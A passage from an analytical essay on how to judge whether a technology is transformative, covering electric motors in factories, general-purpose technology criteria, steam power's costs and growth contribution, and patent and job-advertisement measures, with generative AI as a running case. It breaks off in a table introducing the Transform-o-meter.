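The factory story shows that a technology can succeed after a long delay, but it does not show how likely that is. Writers often use it to argue that a new technology with disappointing results will succeed later. That argument is weak on its own, because technologies that are going to fail also have disappointing results, and nobody retells their stories. To expect a late success, an analyst needs other evidence, such as the reports from 1901 of factories that had already rearranged their floors and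 raised their output.

Even for electricity, it is hard to say how much of the later growth came from motors. Devine relies heavily on engineers and managers of the time, some of whom worked for companies that sold electrical equipment. Owners who had just spent a lot on motors also had reason to praise them. A 20 or 30 per cent gain in such a factory may not be typical, and a factory that rebuilt its production line probably changed other things at the same time.

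The delay was also long because factories already had working engines, shafts and buildings that would last for decades. In 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old shafts. The electricity supply was another cause. In the early 1890s utilities often could not supply large amounts of power, or charged too much for it, and between 1899 and 1909 most factory motors ran on current that manufacturers generated themselves. So part of the delay was spent waiting for electricity to become better and cheaper, not for managers to learn how to use it. A new technology that runs on equipment people already own could spread much faster.

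On the other hand, reorganisation was slow outside factories too. Ding and Dafoe find that electrical inventions also took many decades to spread through armed forces. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for the country to exploit electricity fully. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Steam engines were also slow to change the economy, but forty years should not be treated as a standard waiting time.

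### Judging technologies by use

The historian David Edgerton thinks people misjudge technologies because they arrange history by date of invention. In *The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2006), he points out that a technology's use typically peaks decades after its invention. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, even relative to other sources of power. Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. Since the late 1960s, the world's factories have made many more bicycles each year than cars.

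A history of use also covers more of the world. Few places invent much, but nearly all use technology, and a list of famous inventions leaves out things poor people rely on, such as corrugated iron. A history of use can also show a technology declining and coming back, which a single S-shaped curve cannot. For a short time in the early twentieth century, petrol cars were less common in the United States than either steam or electric cars, and electric cars dominated in Chicago. Fink and colleagues, however, date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973.

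Edgerton does not think heavy use proves importance, and he accepts Fogel's method of comparing a technology with the best alternative. The paper-clip, like the felt-tip pen, is everywhere, but offices could manage without it. He also questions whether "electricity" is one technology. If it includes electronics, it includes computers, and historians can no longer treat electricity and information technology as separate revolutions.

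The contraceptive pill shows how hard it can be to credit a social change to one technology. Judging the Pill only by the change in sexual habits after it arrived would give it too much credit for the sexual revolution of the 1960s, which people often say it caused. Couples also used other contraceptives, and Edgerton notes that annual condom sales in Britain had already grown from around 43 million in 1949 to 150 million by the late 1960s. The Pill was more effective, couples did not have to think about it during sex, and it was the one contraceptive that people could discuss in public. These are good reasons to think it made a difference, but historians still disagree about how much.

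Edgerton admits that nuclear weapons are an exception to his rule. The United States spent nearly $6 trillion on them between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 prices, and built an arsenal too destructive to use. If the weapons deterred a war, they did so without being fired. For a technology like this, an analyst has to look for what governments avoided doing because of it.

A drawback of judging a technology by its use is that the best evidence arrives late. A count of factory power in 1899 would have accurately put electric motors far behind steam, but it would have been a poor guide to their position in 1929.

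### Waiting demand and waiting technologies

In *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, John Wentworth suggests why some technologies find buyers almost at once while others sit unused for centuries. Sometimes people already want something and would pay for it, but nobody knows how to make it. Many inventors tried to build a practical electric lamp or a flying machine, and adoption followed quickly once Edison and the Wright brothers succeeded. In other cases, somebody has the idea early, but it isn't profitable until prices change. Wentworth's main example is the printing press, which he thinks became worthwhile only once paper was cheap.

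He compares choosing a technology to finding the best point within a set of limits. A small change in prices usually leaves the best choice unchanged, but a slightly larger one can suddenly make a different technology better. This could explain why an old idea spreads quickly without any new discovery. If users face different prices, they will switch at different times, and many sudden individual switches can add up to a smooth S-shaped adoption curve.

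Readers of Wentworth's essay pointed out that its examples do not fit the theory neatly. Gutenberg needed paper, but he also found a cheap way to cast durable type. Wentworth says that Thomas Newcomen's early steam engine was not profitable, but mine owners bought hundreds to pump out water. Charles Babbage's mechanical computer may have failed because nobody could cut its gears precisely enough, rather than for lack of customers. One reader also objected that prices often change because of another invention, as when water-powered mills made paper cheaper.

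"Quickly" is also relative. Comin and Mestieri put the average delay for passenger aviation at 26 years from 1903, which was short for its time but not immediate.

The distinction is still useful for working out what limits a technology's spread. The product test matters most when people want a technology that does not work, and the cost test matters more when it works but costs too much. Electric motors in factories fit neither case very well after about 1900. They worked, and many owners could afford them, but much of the benefit came only after someone redesigned the building.

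### Trials, popularity and transformation

A count of adopters can mix people who are trying a technology with people who use it regularly. A farmer who tries hybrid corn in one field is an adopter, and so is a neighbour who plants the whole farm with it. Griliches avoided this problem by measuring the share of land instead of the share of farmers. In the foreword to its 2026 report, WIPO contrasts the telegraph, which took decades to spread worldwide, with the chatbot ChatGPT, which it says gained 100 million users in a month. That figure counts a person who asked one question the same as a person who used it all day. To separate light users from heavy ones, an analyst can ask how many people still use a technology after a year, how often, and for what share of the work it could do.

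Even heavy, lasting use can leave society much as it was. As with Fogel's railroads, a fair test of a technology's effect imagines society without it and gives people time to arrange an alternative. Factories without electric motors, for example, would need their shafts and belts again, and managers would have to put the machines back in rows. A common mistake is to imagine instead that the technology suddenly stops working. Edgerton describes a newspaper article that did this with computers and concluded that the world would barely function. But suddenly losing almost anything people rely on would be disastrous, even if they could easily replace it.

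## Combining the tests into a verdict

The three tests may give conflicting results. The shipping container did badly on the product test but still changed world trade. The felt-tip pen is cheap and is on almost every desk, but hardly anyone thinks it changed society. Economists' best-developed way of combining such results is to ask whether something is a general-purpose technology.

### General-purpose technologies

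The three standard features (wide use, continued improvement and further innovation) come from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. They argue that improving the technology leads to further innovation by making research more productive in the industries that use it. They suggest the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples.

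These features reinforce one another. When chips get faster, a hearing aid maker has more reason to design a better hearing aid. If it sells, the chipmaker has more reason to improve the chip. But each company considers only its own profit, and neither knows what the other will invent next. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that both will probably do too little research, and do it too late. A general-purpose technology can therefore fall short of its potential even when there is no technical obstacle.

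Bekar and colleagues use six more detailed criteria. They apply them to electricity and to the three-masted sailing ship, which began carrying Europeans across the oceans in the fifteenth century.

| Criterion | Electricity | Three-masted ship |
|---|---|---|
| Develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies | Generators, transformers, power lines | Rigging, hull design, navigation |
| Makes many further inventions possible | Household appliances, computers | Better marine insurance, joint-stock companies |
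| Some of these transform society | Ford's assembly line, then cars and suburbs | Global trade, European colonies |
| Has no close substitute | Nothing else can run a computer | Nothing else crossed oceans as well before the iron steamship |
| Has a wide range of applications | Nearly every home and industry | Freight, passengers, war, messages, exploration |
| Starts crude and improves | Early generators such as the magneto | The Portuguese caravel |

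None of the six items on Bekar and colleagues' list is about price. They bring cost in indirectly, by saying that a technology has to become efficient before most of the economy will adopt it. The list therefore covers the product and diffusion tests much better than the cost test.

Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave economic growth out of their definition of a general-purpose technology. Some economists define such technologies partly by their lasting effect on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues object that this assumes technologies with these traits always raise growth, when whether they do is worth studying. Lasers, for example, are used by shops, hospitals and astronomers, often for work that nothing else could do, but they fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval.

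Carlaw and Lipsey simulated an economy in which several general-purpose technologies arrive at unpredictable times and overlap. A new arrival had no consistent effect on growth, because the effects of technologies at different stages often cancelled out. But when they prevented new ones from arriving, growth slowed and eventually stopped. In this model, general-purpose technologies keep growth going but need not produce a boom that shows up in the statistics.

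The third criterion partly undermines the attempt to define the class by technical traits alone. Whether an invention transforms society depends on its effects, which people can usually judge only in hindsight.

### Products, processes and forms of organisation

In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies from the last eleven thousand years and sort them into three groups. Wikipedia's article *General-purpose technology* reproduces this grouping.

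| Group | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Products (14) | Wheel, bronze, iron, water wheel, three-masted ship, steam engine, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity, motor vehicle, aeroplane, computer, internet |
| Processes (7) | Domesticating plants, domesticating animals, smelting ore, writing, printing, biotechnology, nanotechnology |
| Forms of organisation (3) | Factory system, mass production, lean production |

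Whether a technology is grouped as a process or a product depends on how one names it, as it did with the press and the printed book. Smelting is a process that yields a product, bronze, and the technology could be named after either.

The cost test is hard to apply to the last group, since nobody sells a factory system by the unit. An analyst would have to use the price of the cloth or cars that the factory makes.

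### Field's objections

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category is useful and questions whether steam, electricity and computers have enough in common to belong in one class. Bekar and colleagues answer that economists often group things that differ in detail. For example, economists distinguish monopolies from competitive industries, although no exact number of firms separates the two. Bekar and colleagues argue that a theory of growth needs some such simplification, but accept that historians may not find this one helpful.

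Field also thinks that writers on general-purpose technologies get the history wrong. They often treat the dynamo as the decisive invention in electric power, whereas he thinks it was the steam turbine, which made commercial electricity possible. Bekar and colleagues reply that the technology is the whole body of knowledge about generating and distributing electricity, rather than any single machine. This is reasonable, but it makes "electricity" a very broad category. They credit it with helping to bring about computers, the internet and social media, and by that standard nearly any recent invention could count in its favour.

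Other critics have used patents. Moser and Nicholas found in 2004 that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of industries than those citing chemical ones, and concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues point out that a patent for a radio or a washing machine rarely cites the invention of electric power, because everyone takes it for granted. Factory owners also patented little of what they learned about rearranging their machines.

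Bekar and colleagues argue that evidence can prove that something is a general-purpose technology, but can rarely prove that it is not. They borrow an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which finding an angel would prove that angels exist, but failing to find one would not rule them out. That makes the label too easy to defend. They allow that a narrow enough claim can be disproved, as with the felt-tip pen, whose uses are few enough to list. A forecaster can also make a claim possible to disprove by setting a date and a threshold in advance.

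These replies keep the category useful for sorting technologies but make it less useful for forecasting. If lasers qualify as transformative, the label alone does not imply a surge in growth, which is often what people have in mind when they call AI transformative.

### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) divides inventions into three kinds according to how long each raises the growth of output per hour.

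The light bulb is an example of a technology that boosts growth temporarily. Suppose better lighting makes workers 5 per cent more productive, and workplaces take ten years to install it. Growth in output per hour is about half a percentage point higher during those ten years. Once every workplace has the bulbs, growth returns to its old rate, though output per hour stays 5 per cent higher than it would have been without them.

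The dynamo represents general-purpose technologies. Each new use of electric power, such as the redesigned factory, gives another boost like the light bulb's. If each decade brought a new use that raised output per hour by 5 per cent, output per hour would be 28 per cent higher after fifty years.

The microscope is an invention of a method of invention, which means it makes research more productive. Baily and colleagues expect such inventions to raise growth for a long time. How long probably depends on whether discoveries get harder to make. If they do, one better instrument might speed up growth for a few decades and then only help keep it from falling.

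One invention can belong to more than one kind. Edison's first power stations sold current mainly for light bulbs, and that income helped pay for the network that later ran electric motors.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other material, is both a dynamo and a microscope. They argue that it is spreading quickly, is still improving and has already led to further products such as programming assistants and more capable robots. They also think it can help researchers with observation, analysis, communication and organisation, for example by sharpening a telescope's blurred image of a galaxy or simulating part of a drug trial.

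The 2025 paper says there is "substantial evidence" that generative AI belongs to both classes. A year later, Baily, Byrne and colleagues were more cautious. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026) calls the evidence "suggestive" in its summary, and in its conclusion finds strong evidence only of generative AI's potential.

Some of their evidence about research shows interest in AI rather than results. They count patents related to AI and companies that mention AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover", which a company can do without having discovered anything. About 60 public companies a quarter made such mentions after a sudden rise in 2023.

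Baily and colleagues also warn that earlier computing, including older kinds of AI, already accounts for part of recent productivity growth, and that its effect may be fading. Generative AI might have to add a good deal just to keep growth at its current rate, so someone who saw unchanged growth figures could wrongly conclude that generative AI had done nothing.

### The dispute over AI

In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argued that calling AI a general-purpose technology was premature and would probably turn out to be wrong. They accepted that AI had many uses but denied that it was widely used. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of American job advertisements in the information industry, which had the highest share, and 0.5 per cent or less in most other industries. In a government survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 per cent of American firms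 used or were testing any one kind of AI.

They also thought AI had close substitutes. A personnel department that used it to analyse staff records could go back to people and older software. They thought AI behaved more like a large technical system than a single technology. The term describes networks, such as telecommunications, in which equipment, companies and rules develop together. Progress in AI depends on chips, data and algorithms, and different users press for different improvements. Carmakers want chips that use little power, while hospitals want algorithms whose decisions doctors can understand.

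The figures on AI use are badly out of date because they predate ChatGPT. Baily and colleagues report that about 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026, and that 31 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills in May of that year. The surveys and definitions differ, so the gap between the old and new figures is not a reliable measure of growth, but the claim that AI is "not widely used" is now much harder to defend.

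The argument about systems is weak because electricity also needs generators, wires and appliances that develop together, and because Bekar and colleagues make such a cluster their first criterion.

The argument about substitutes depends on the job, and an example from 2021 is little evidence about later uses. Bekar and colleagues also expect technologies to enter the class gradually. They think the electronic computer clearly did not belong in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, but they see no obvious date when it joined. Vannuccini and Prytkova could therefore have been right about AI in 2021 even if their judgment no longer holds. They already thought then that AI resembled an invention of a method of invention, so they agree with Baily and colleagues on the microscope comparison.

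The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* in June 2025. In it, Calvino, Haerle and Liu find that generative AI appears to have all three features in the standard definition, but they say only that it has "considerable potential to qualify". They expect the technology to raise productivity mainly by prompting further inventions, perhaps after a delay, and they think the full benefit will depend on government policy.

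Most of this disagreement is about which definition to use and how early to apply it. Generative AI meets the three-part definition fairly easily, but the six criteria are harder to satisfy because they require some of the resulting inventions to be transforming society already.

### The steam engine, test by test

A technology can pass the three tests decades apart, as the steam engine did in Britain.

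Steam power passed the **product test** in about 1830. Mine owners used Thomas Newcomen's engines to pump out water long before this, but in 1760 Britain still got fourteen times as much power from water as from steam. Water wheels were a close substitute wherever there was a suitable river. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg note in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that water power was cheap but limited factories to places with the right terrain and climate. Steam engines could go anywhere that coal could. They could also pull trains, which water wheels could not, and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830. Someone who cared mainly about mines would choose an earlier date.

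Steam power passed the cost test in about 1850. It became much cheaper after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) finds that its cost in a typical Lancashire mill was the same in 1830 as in 1800.

| Year | Yearly cost of one horsepower | Steam horsepower in Britain | Steam's share of power from steam, water and wind |
|---|---|---|---|
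| 1760 | £33.50 (in mines) | 5,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | £20.40 | 35,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | £20.40 | 165,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | £8.00 | 2,060,000 | 90% |
| 1907–10 | £4.00 | 9,659,000 | 98% |

The next large saving in coal came from high-pressure steam. Engineers in Cornwall used it early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive there. Mill owners in Lancashire had cheap coal and cared more about reliability, so high pressure did not pay for them until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Newcomen's engines had burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and Watt's about 12.5. Engines burned 5 pounds by the middle of the century and 2 by the early twentieth.

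An analyst who followed the purchase price of engines would have missed the early progress. Between 1760 and 1830, that price rose from £42 to £60 per horsepower, while the yearly cost of using an engine fell by more than a third.

Steam passed the **diffusion test** in about 1870, when it supplied 90 per cent of the power in the table. A logistic curve fitted to the shares for 1800 and 1870 implies that steam took about 88 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, compared with 31 for electric motors in American factories. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used nearly half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any. Steamships took longer to spread because coal took up cargo space on long voyages. Their economic limit was about 3,500 miles in 1870, and voyages from Britain to California or the Far East did not become profitable until the 1890s.

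### How much steam added to growth

Crafts also estimated what steam contributed to the British economy. He used growth accounting, a method of dividing economic growth among its sources. The basic formula is:

> Growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

To isolate one technology, Crafts separates its equipment from other capital and its productivity from that of the rest of the economy. Steam's contribution to the growth of output per worker is then:

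> Contribution = (steam equipment's share of income × growth of steam equipment per worker) + (steam services' share of output × growth of total factor productivity in supplying them)

The first term covers the effect of more engines, and the second covers the effect of better ones. Between 1870 and 1910, the engines that powered mines and factories earned about 2.2 per cent of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Multiplying these gives 0.09 percentage points a year.

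For the second term, Crafts used Fogel's idea of a social saving. Adjusted for inflation, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the difference by the 9.659 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year. Together with the first term, this brings the engines' contribution to 0.14 points a year.

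| Percentage points a year | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam therefore added almost nothing to growth during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution peaked about eighty years after Watt's engine, when the whole economy was growing by roughly 2.4 per cent a year. Over the full 150 years, its contributions add up to about a 29 per cent increase in output per worker.

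By the same method, computers and communications equipment added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, and 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which Crafts thinks could account for nearly 0.2 points.

These figures depend on what we assume would have happened without steam. Fogel argued that investors would have put their money elsewhere and earned a normal return, so only the second term should count. That would cut steam's contribution in 1850–70 from 0.41 points to 0.21. But Crafts leaves out the gains that steam brought to other industries. He thinks they were negligible before 1850 because the main textile machines had been designed for other sources of power. They may have been considerable afterwards, when smoother engines helped factories and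 cities grow.

Even if we allow generously for such gains, steam would probably fall far short of both of the economists' growth thresholds for transformative AI. Yet steam is one of the first technologies people think of when they compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. Predicting that AI will be "as big as steam" is therefore very different from predicting 30 per cent annual growth.

### Whether a technology must pass all three tests

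A technology can be transformative without passing every test, as nuclear weapons were. They pass the product test, because one aircraft could suddenly do what had taken hundreds of bombers. But they do badly on cost, because they were enormously expensive. Fewer than a dozen states have ever built them, and only one has used them in war. But governments, including those that never owned any, rearranged their alliances, war plans and treaties around them.

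Nuclear weapons would probably not count as a general-purpose technology either, because they have one use and few industries build on them. (The economist Vernon Ruttan, cited in *General purpose technology*, did include nuclear *energy* among six general-purpose technologies that American military spending helped to develop.) Lasers are a general-purpose technology but caused little upheaval. So being general-purpose is neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to be transformative.

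A close substitute for a technology must match it on both result and cost. A technology can lack one because nothing else gives the same result, as with nuclear weapons, or because everything else costs far more, as with the printed book. A better rule would therefore require a technology to pass the product test or the cost test, but not necessarily both. It would also require the technology to change how people organise their work, laws or habits, since that is what transforming a society means. Wide adoption often helps to explain such a change, but it isn't essential.

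Low prices attract buyers, and larger production tends to lower prices. Because of this, when a technology passes both the cost test and a test of adoption, the two results are not separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that cheap production is three times as common among transformative technologies as among others, and so is wide adoption. If the two were independent, finding both would multiply the odds that a technology is transformative by nine. But cheap things tend to spread anyway. If 95 per cent of cheap transformative technologies spread widely, and so do 80 per cent of cheap ordinary ones, then finding wide adoption after cheap production multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Together the two findings multiply the odds by about 3.6. If the odds started at 1 to 20, the probability rises to about 15 per cent instead of 31.

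Signs of reorganisation are more informative, because many cheap and popular products leave society much as it was.

### A historical scorecard

The table applies this rule to six technologies, scoring steam at two dates. The scores are rough judgements and could differ for another place or year.

| Technology, place and date | Product | Cost | Adoption | Reorganisation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
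| Printing with movable type, Europe, 1600 | Weak: readers already had books | Strong: books became far cheaper | Strong | Strong: schools, commerce, religion | Transformative |
| Steam power, Britain, 1800 | Weak outside mines | Weak: water was still cheaper for many jobs | Weak: 21% of power | Weak | Not yet transformative |
| Steam power, Britain, 1870 | Strong: railways | Strong: yearly cost down by 61% since 1800 | Strong: 90% of power | Strong: industrial cities, fast travel | Transformative |
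| Electric power, American factories, 1929 | Strong: a motor for each machine | Moderate: small fuel savings, but cheaper supply | Strong: 78% of power | Strong: new factory layouts | Transformative for manufacturing |
| Shipping container, world trade, 2000 | Weak: the same goods by the same seas | Strong: loading cost a small fraction of what it had | Strong | Strong: new ports, production spread across countries | Transformative for trade |
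| Nuclear weapons, world politics, 1996 | Strong: sudden destruction of whole cities | Weak: trillions of dollars | Very weak: a few states | Strong: alliances, war plans, treaties | Transformative for war and diplomacy |
| Felt-tip pen, rich countries, 2000 | Weak: many other pens | Weak: little cheaper than other pens | Strong | Weak | Not transformative |

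## Judging a technology before its effects are known

The scorecard was fairly easy to fill in because the technologies' effects are now known. In 1800 nobody could know what share of British power steam would supply in 1870. Someone judging a new technology has a prototype, a price and other people's hopes to go on, and past successes are a less reliable guide than they seem.

### Why hindsight makes the tests easier

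Historians mostly write about inventions that worked. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) lists dozens of technologies with rough dates for their stages of development. Most entries start from a Wikipedia article called "History of" something, and failed inventions rarely get such an article. Perpetual motion machines are an exception, listed with the comment that none of them work. Using such a list to estimate how often inventions succeed would give far too high an answer.

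Hindsight also hides how bad the early versions were. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), an article for AI Impacts, gives several examples. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message about as long as two tweets, and failed completely after three weeks. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Engineers who want to reach a milestone first usually give up everything the milestone does not require. For example, the first aircraft to cross the Atlantic nonstop was a converted bomber with no room for bombs, and it crash-landed in Ireland.

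Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. The American government needed a usable bomb quickly and had very little material to make it from, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything.

Many of these technologies then improved very fast. Between 1800 and 1945, the intensity of the best artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the laser was invented in 1960, that intensity doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the invention.

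A poor first version is therefore weak evidence against a technology, but it isn't evidence for it. Korzekwa's examples come from a list of advances that people already considered remarkable, which leaves out poor first versions that never improved. Korzekwa warns about this bias and gives a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of the article's four patterns is mostly wrong.

Expert opinion may not settle whether a new technology will be transformative. Alexander Fleming insisted that penicillin was suitable only for surface infections, and doubts about the drug held up its development for about ten years. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. But experts have presumably also been right to doubt many other designs.

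The main use of a technology can be the hardest thing to foresee. Bekar and colleagues note that people often invent a technology for one specific job and are surprised when it spreads across the economy, as computers and the internet did. An analyst who applied the product test in 1950 would have compared computers with other ways of doing calculations, and could not have included email or word processing. The analyst would have been right to conclude that computers were not transformative in 1950, but badly wrong to forecast the same for 1990.

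### Nanotechnology and hydrogen fuel cells

Some technologies look promising from the start. Bekar and colleagues give the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. Citing a book from 1996, they say its potential to become a general-purpose technology was clear early on. The same three economists included it in their 2005 list of 24 such technologies. Fifteen years later, Sempere judged that nanotechnology had not even got started. The disagreement may partly be about definitions, since chipmakers already work at this scale. Still, nanotechnology was listed alongside the wheel and the steam engine more because of what people expected of it than because of what it had done.

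Bekar and colleagues say that three things decide whether a technology fulfils its potential: its nature, how strongly it interacts with other technologies, and how efficiently it does its job. They say hydrogen fuel cells, which make electricity by combining hydrogen with oxygen, have fallen short on efficiency, "at least to date". Such cases are hard to forecast because a technology that needs another ten years can look the same as one that will never succeed.

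Early economic models assumed that everyone could recognise a general-purpose technology when it arrived and predict its value over its whole life. A 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg more realistically allowed a candidate to fail if nobody developed enough supporting technologies. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that economic models still offer little insight into when the next big idea will come. These models are more useful for predicting which firms will adopt it once somebody has identified it.

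### Looking for early signs in patents

Economists have tried to identify these technologies sooner by looking at which patents later inventors cite. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, started with almost three million American patents from 1967 to 1999 and kept the 780 with the most citations. They then calculated how widely the citations were spread:

> Generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

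Each *s* is the share of a patent's citations that come from one class of technology. If a patent has ten citations, with five from one class, three from another and two from a third, its generality is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. If all ten came from one class, the generality would be zero. Patents with few citations tend to score too low, so Hall and Trajtenberg multiply the result by *n* ÷ (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of citations. This raises the score in the example from 0.62 to 0.69.

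Generality alone mostly picked out chemical patents. One reason is that the American patent office divides chemistry into many closely related classes, which makes a chemical patent's influence look broader than it is. Growth in patenting picked out computing, and long delays before citation often picked out old, slow-moving fields such as packaging. Hall and Trajtenberg therefore combined measures, looking for patents in the top fifth of the 780 for generality, for the generality of the patents that cited them, and for growth in their class over the next five years.

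Twenty patents passed under at least one of five ways of classifying technologies. Eighteen were in information and communication technology, including seven for software and four for internet commerce and communication. The other two were for absorbable surgical stitches and a process useful in papermaking and sewage treatment.

Hall and Trajtenberg call this a "qualified success". But they judged the list partly by whether it fitted what everybody already knew by 2004, that computers and the internet mattered. A harder test would have been to see what the method predicted from the data available in 1985.

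Recognizing important patents early by their citations would have been difficult, because citations take so long to arrive. Siemens's 1976 patent on computer architecture received essentially no citations until after it expired in 1994, and then received more than 200. Kelly and colleagues' comparison of patent texts has the same drawback, since it also needs later patents. The owners of another patent on Hall and Trajtenberg's list, from 1983, eventually enforced it against companies such as Microsoft and Apple. Hall and Trajtenberg doubt that it was originally meant for internet commerce, so even someone who studied it carefully in 1985 could have missed why it would matter.

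Electricity did badly on a citation test that it should have passed easily. In *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) counted how often patents from 1976 to 2002 cited patents from the 1920s. The electrical patents were very original, in that they rarely cited earlier work. But they received fewer citations than other patents, and those citations stopped sooner and came from a narrow range of industries.

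Bekar and colleagues object that Moser and Nicholas's study left out computers and communications for lack of data. They also question how it credited inventions. One of the most general patents in the study was for an electric contact, but Moser and Nicholas attributed the patent's importance to chemistry because the contact used an alloy of silver and copper.

According to Bekar and colleagues, if later patents in many fields build on a technology, it has made at least that many further inventions possible, but a lack of citations cannot show that it made none possible. They would rely instead on historical research into all six of their criteria, and they accept that a claim becomes doubtful if nobody can find evidence for some of them.

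A forecaster needs probabilities rather than proof, so can learn something when a technology fails a test for being transformative. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test misses transformative technologies. A test that missed electricity could easily miss others, so failing it should only slightly lower the probability that a technology is transformative.

The strength of the evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology also depends on which patents researchers count as AI. *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* compares four definitions, under which AI made up anywhere from 3 to 17 per cent of American patents. Only 1.36 per cent met all four. The narrowest definition gave the strongest signs of a general-purpose technology.

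### Looking for early signs in job advertisements

Companies often advertise for people with new skills years before the patent office grants them a patent. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, used 202 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019. They looked for 21 technologies from the "hype cycle", a yearly list of emerging technologies by the research firm Gartner, and ranked them on four measures:

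- how evenly the advertisements were spread across industries
- how many of them were for research jobs
- what share of them were for research jobs
- how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries

Both measures of spread use the Gini coefficient, which economists normally apply to income inequality. It is 0 if every industry has an equal share of the advertisements and 1 if a single industry has them all.

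In 2019 machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data, ranked at or near the top on all four measures. Cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications did well on most of them. Blockchain, 3D printing and nanotechnology looked unlikely to become general-purpose technologies in their current form. Machine learning also overlapped heavily with several related skills. Of the advertisements that mentioned natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), 54 per cent also mentioned machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore treat the whole group as the candidate general-purpose technology.

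They also checked their rankings against patents. The advertisements helped predict how many patents a technology would have five years later, even after allowing for how many it already had. The advertisements were worse at predicting how many fields those patents would cover, and that link disappeared at six years.

The 2010 figures show that the method gives little warning. Only telecommunications stood out that year, and machine learning did not look like a general-purpose technology. Its commercial promise became clear in 2012, after an image-recognition contest. Quantum computing ranked low in 2019, but Goldfarb and colleagues say it may be too early to tell.

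The ranking is also limited because one of the 21 technologies has to come first even if none of them will change much. Goldfarb and colleagues could not set a minimum score for a general-purpose technology because they had no data on an established one at the same early stage. They also had to leave out mobile phones, tablets and drones, which did not match any particular skill in the data. A company may list a fashionable skill and never use it, and researchers may use a technology without improving it, as most microscope users do.

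Other early measures have a similar problem. *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?* (DeSantis, 2024) counts start-ups, investment, patents, publications and national strategies. All of these rise when people expect a technology to matter, even if those expectations are wrong.

### Continuous forecasting

Most forecasts are out of date soon after publication. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), written for the US government, proposes a continuous forecasting system. Its operators would start with historical data and keep adding new information. They would describe several possible futures instead of picking the most likely one, and watch for signposts, which are measurable events that make one of those futures more likely. For example, they could work out in advance how expensive petrol would have to become, and how good batteries would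 have to be for their price, before drivers started to abandon petrol cars.

The National Research Council wants a system in which experts would judge the importance of new signals and a large and varied public would suggest possibilities the experts had missed. It also wants the system to include technologies that disappointed their inventors, which would correct some of the bias towards successful technologies.

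The design has practical weaknesses. An open system attracts a lot of noise, and it needs many contributors who have a reason to stay active. Companies keep some of the most useful data secret, so the operators would have to estimate it indirectly. There can also be too much data. Comparing every item in a set of a million with every other could take a trillion calculations. If only one comparison in a million looked like a pattern by chance, analysts would still have a million false leads.

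The National Research Council points out that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate, and prefers to judge forecasts by whether they lead to better decisions. This is sensible for a government department, but a decision can turn out well by luck. A system that offers many futures and constantly revises them can also hardly ever be wrong, so its operators would need to record dated probabilities that somebody could score.

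### The Transform-o-meter

Torres (2022) proposes a much simpler method in *The Transform-o-meter*. The user scores an innovation from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria and converts the total to a percentage. The method began as a paper for a university course in Mexico, and it covers ideas as well as machines.

| Criterion | What earns 5 marks | Wheel | World Wide Web | Communism |
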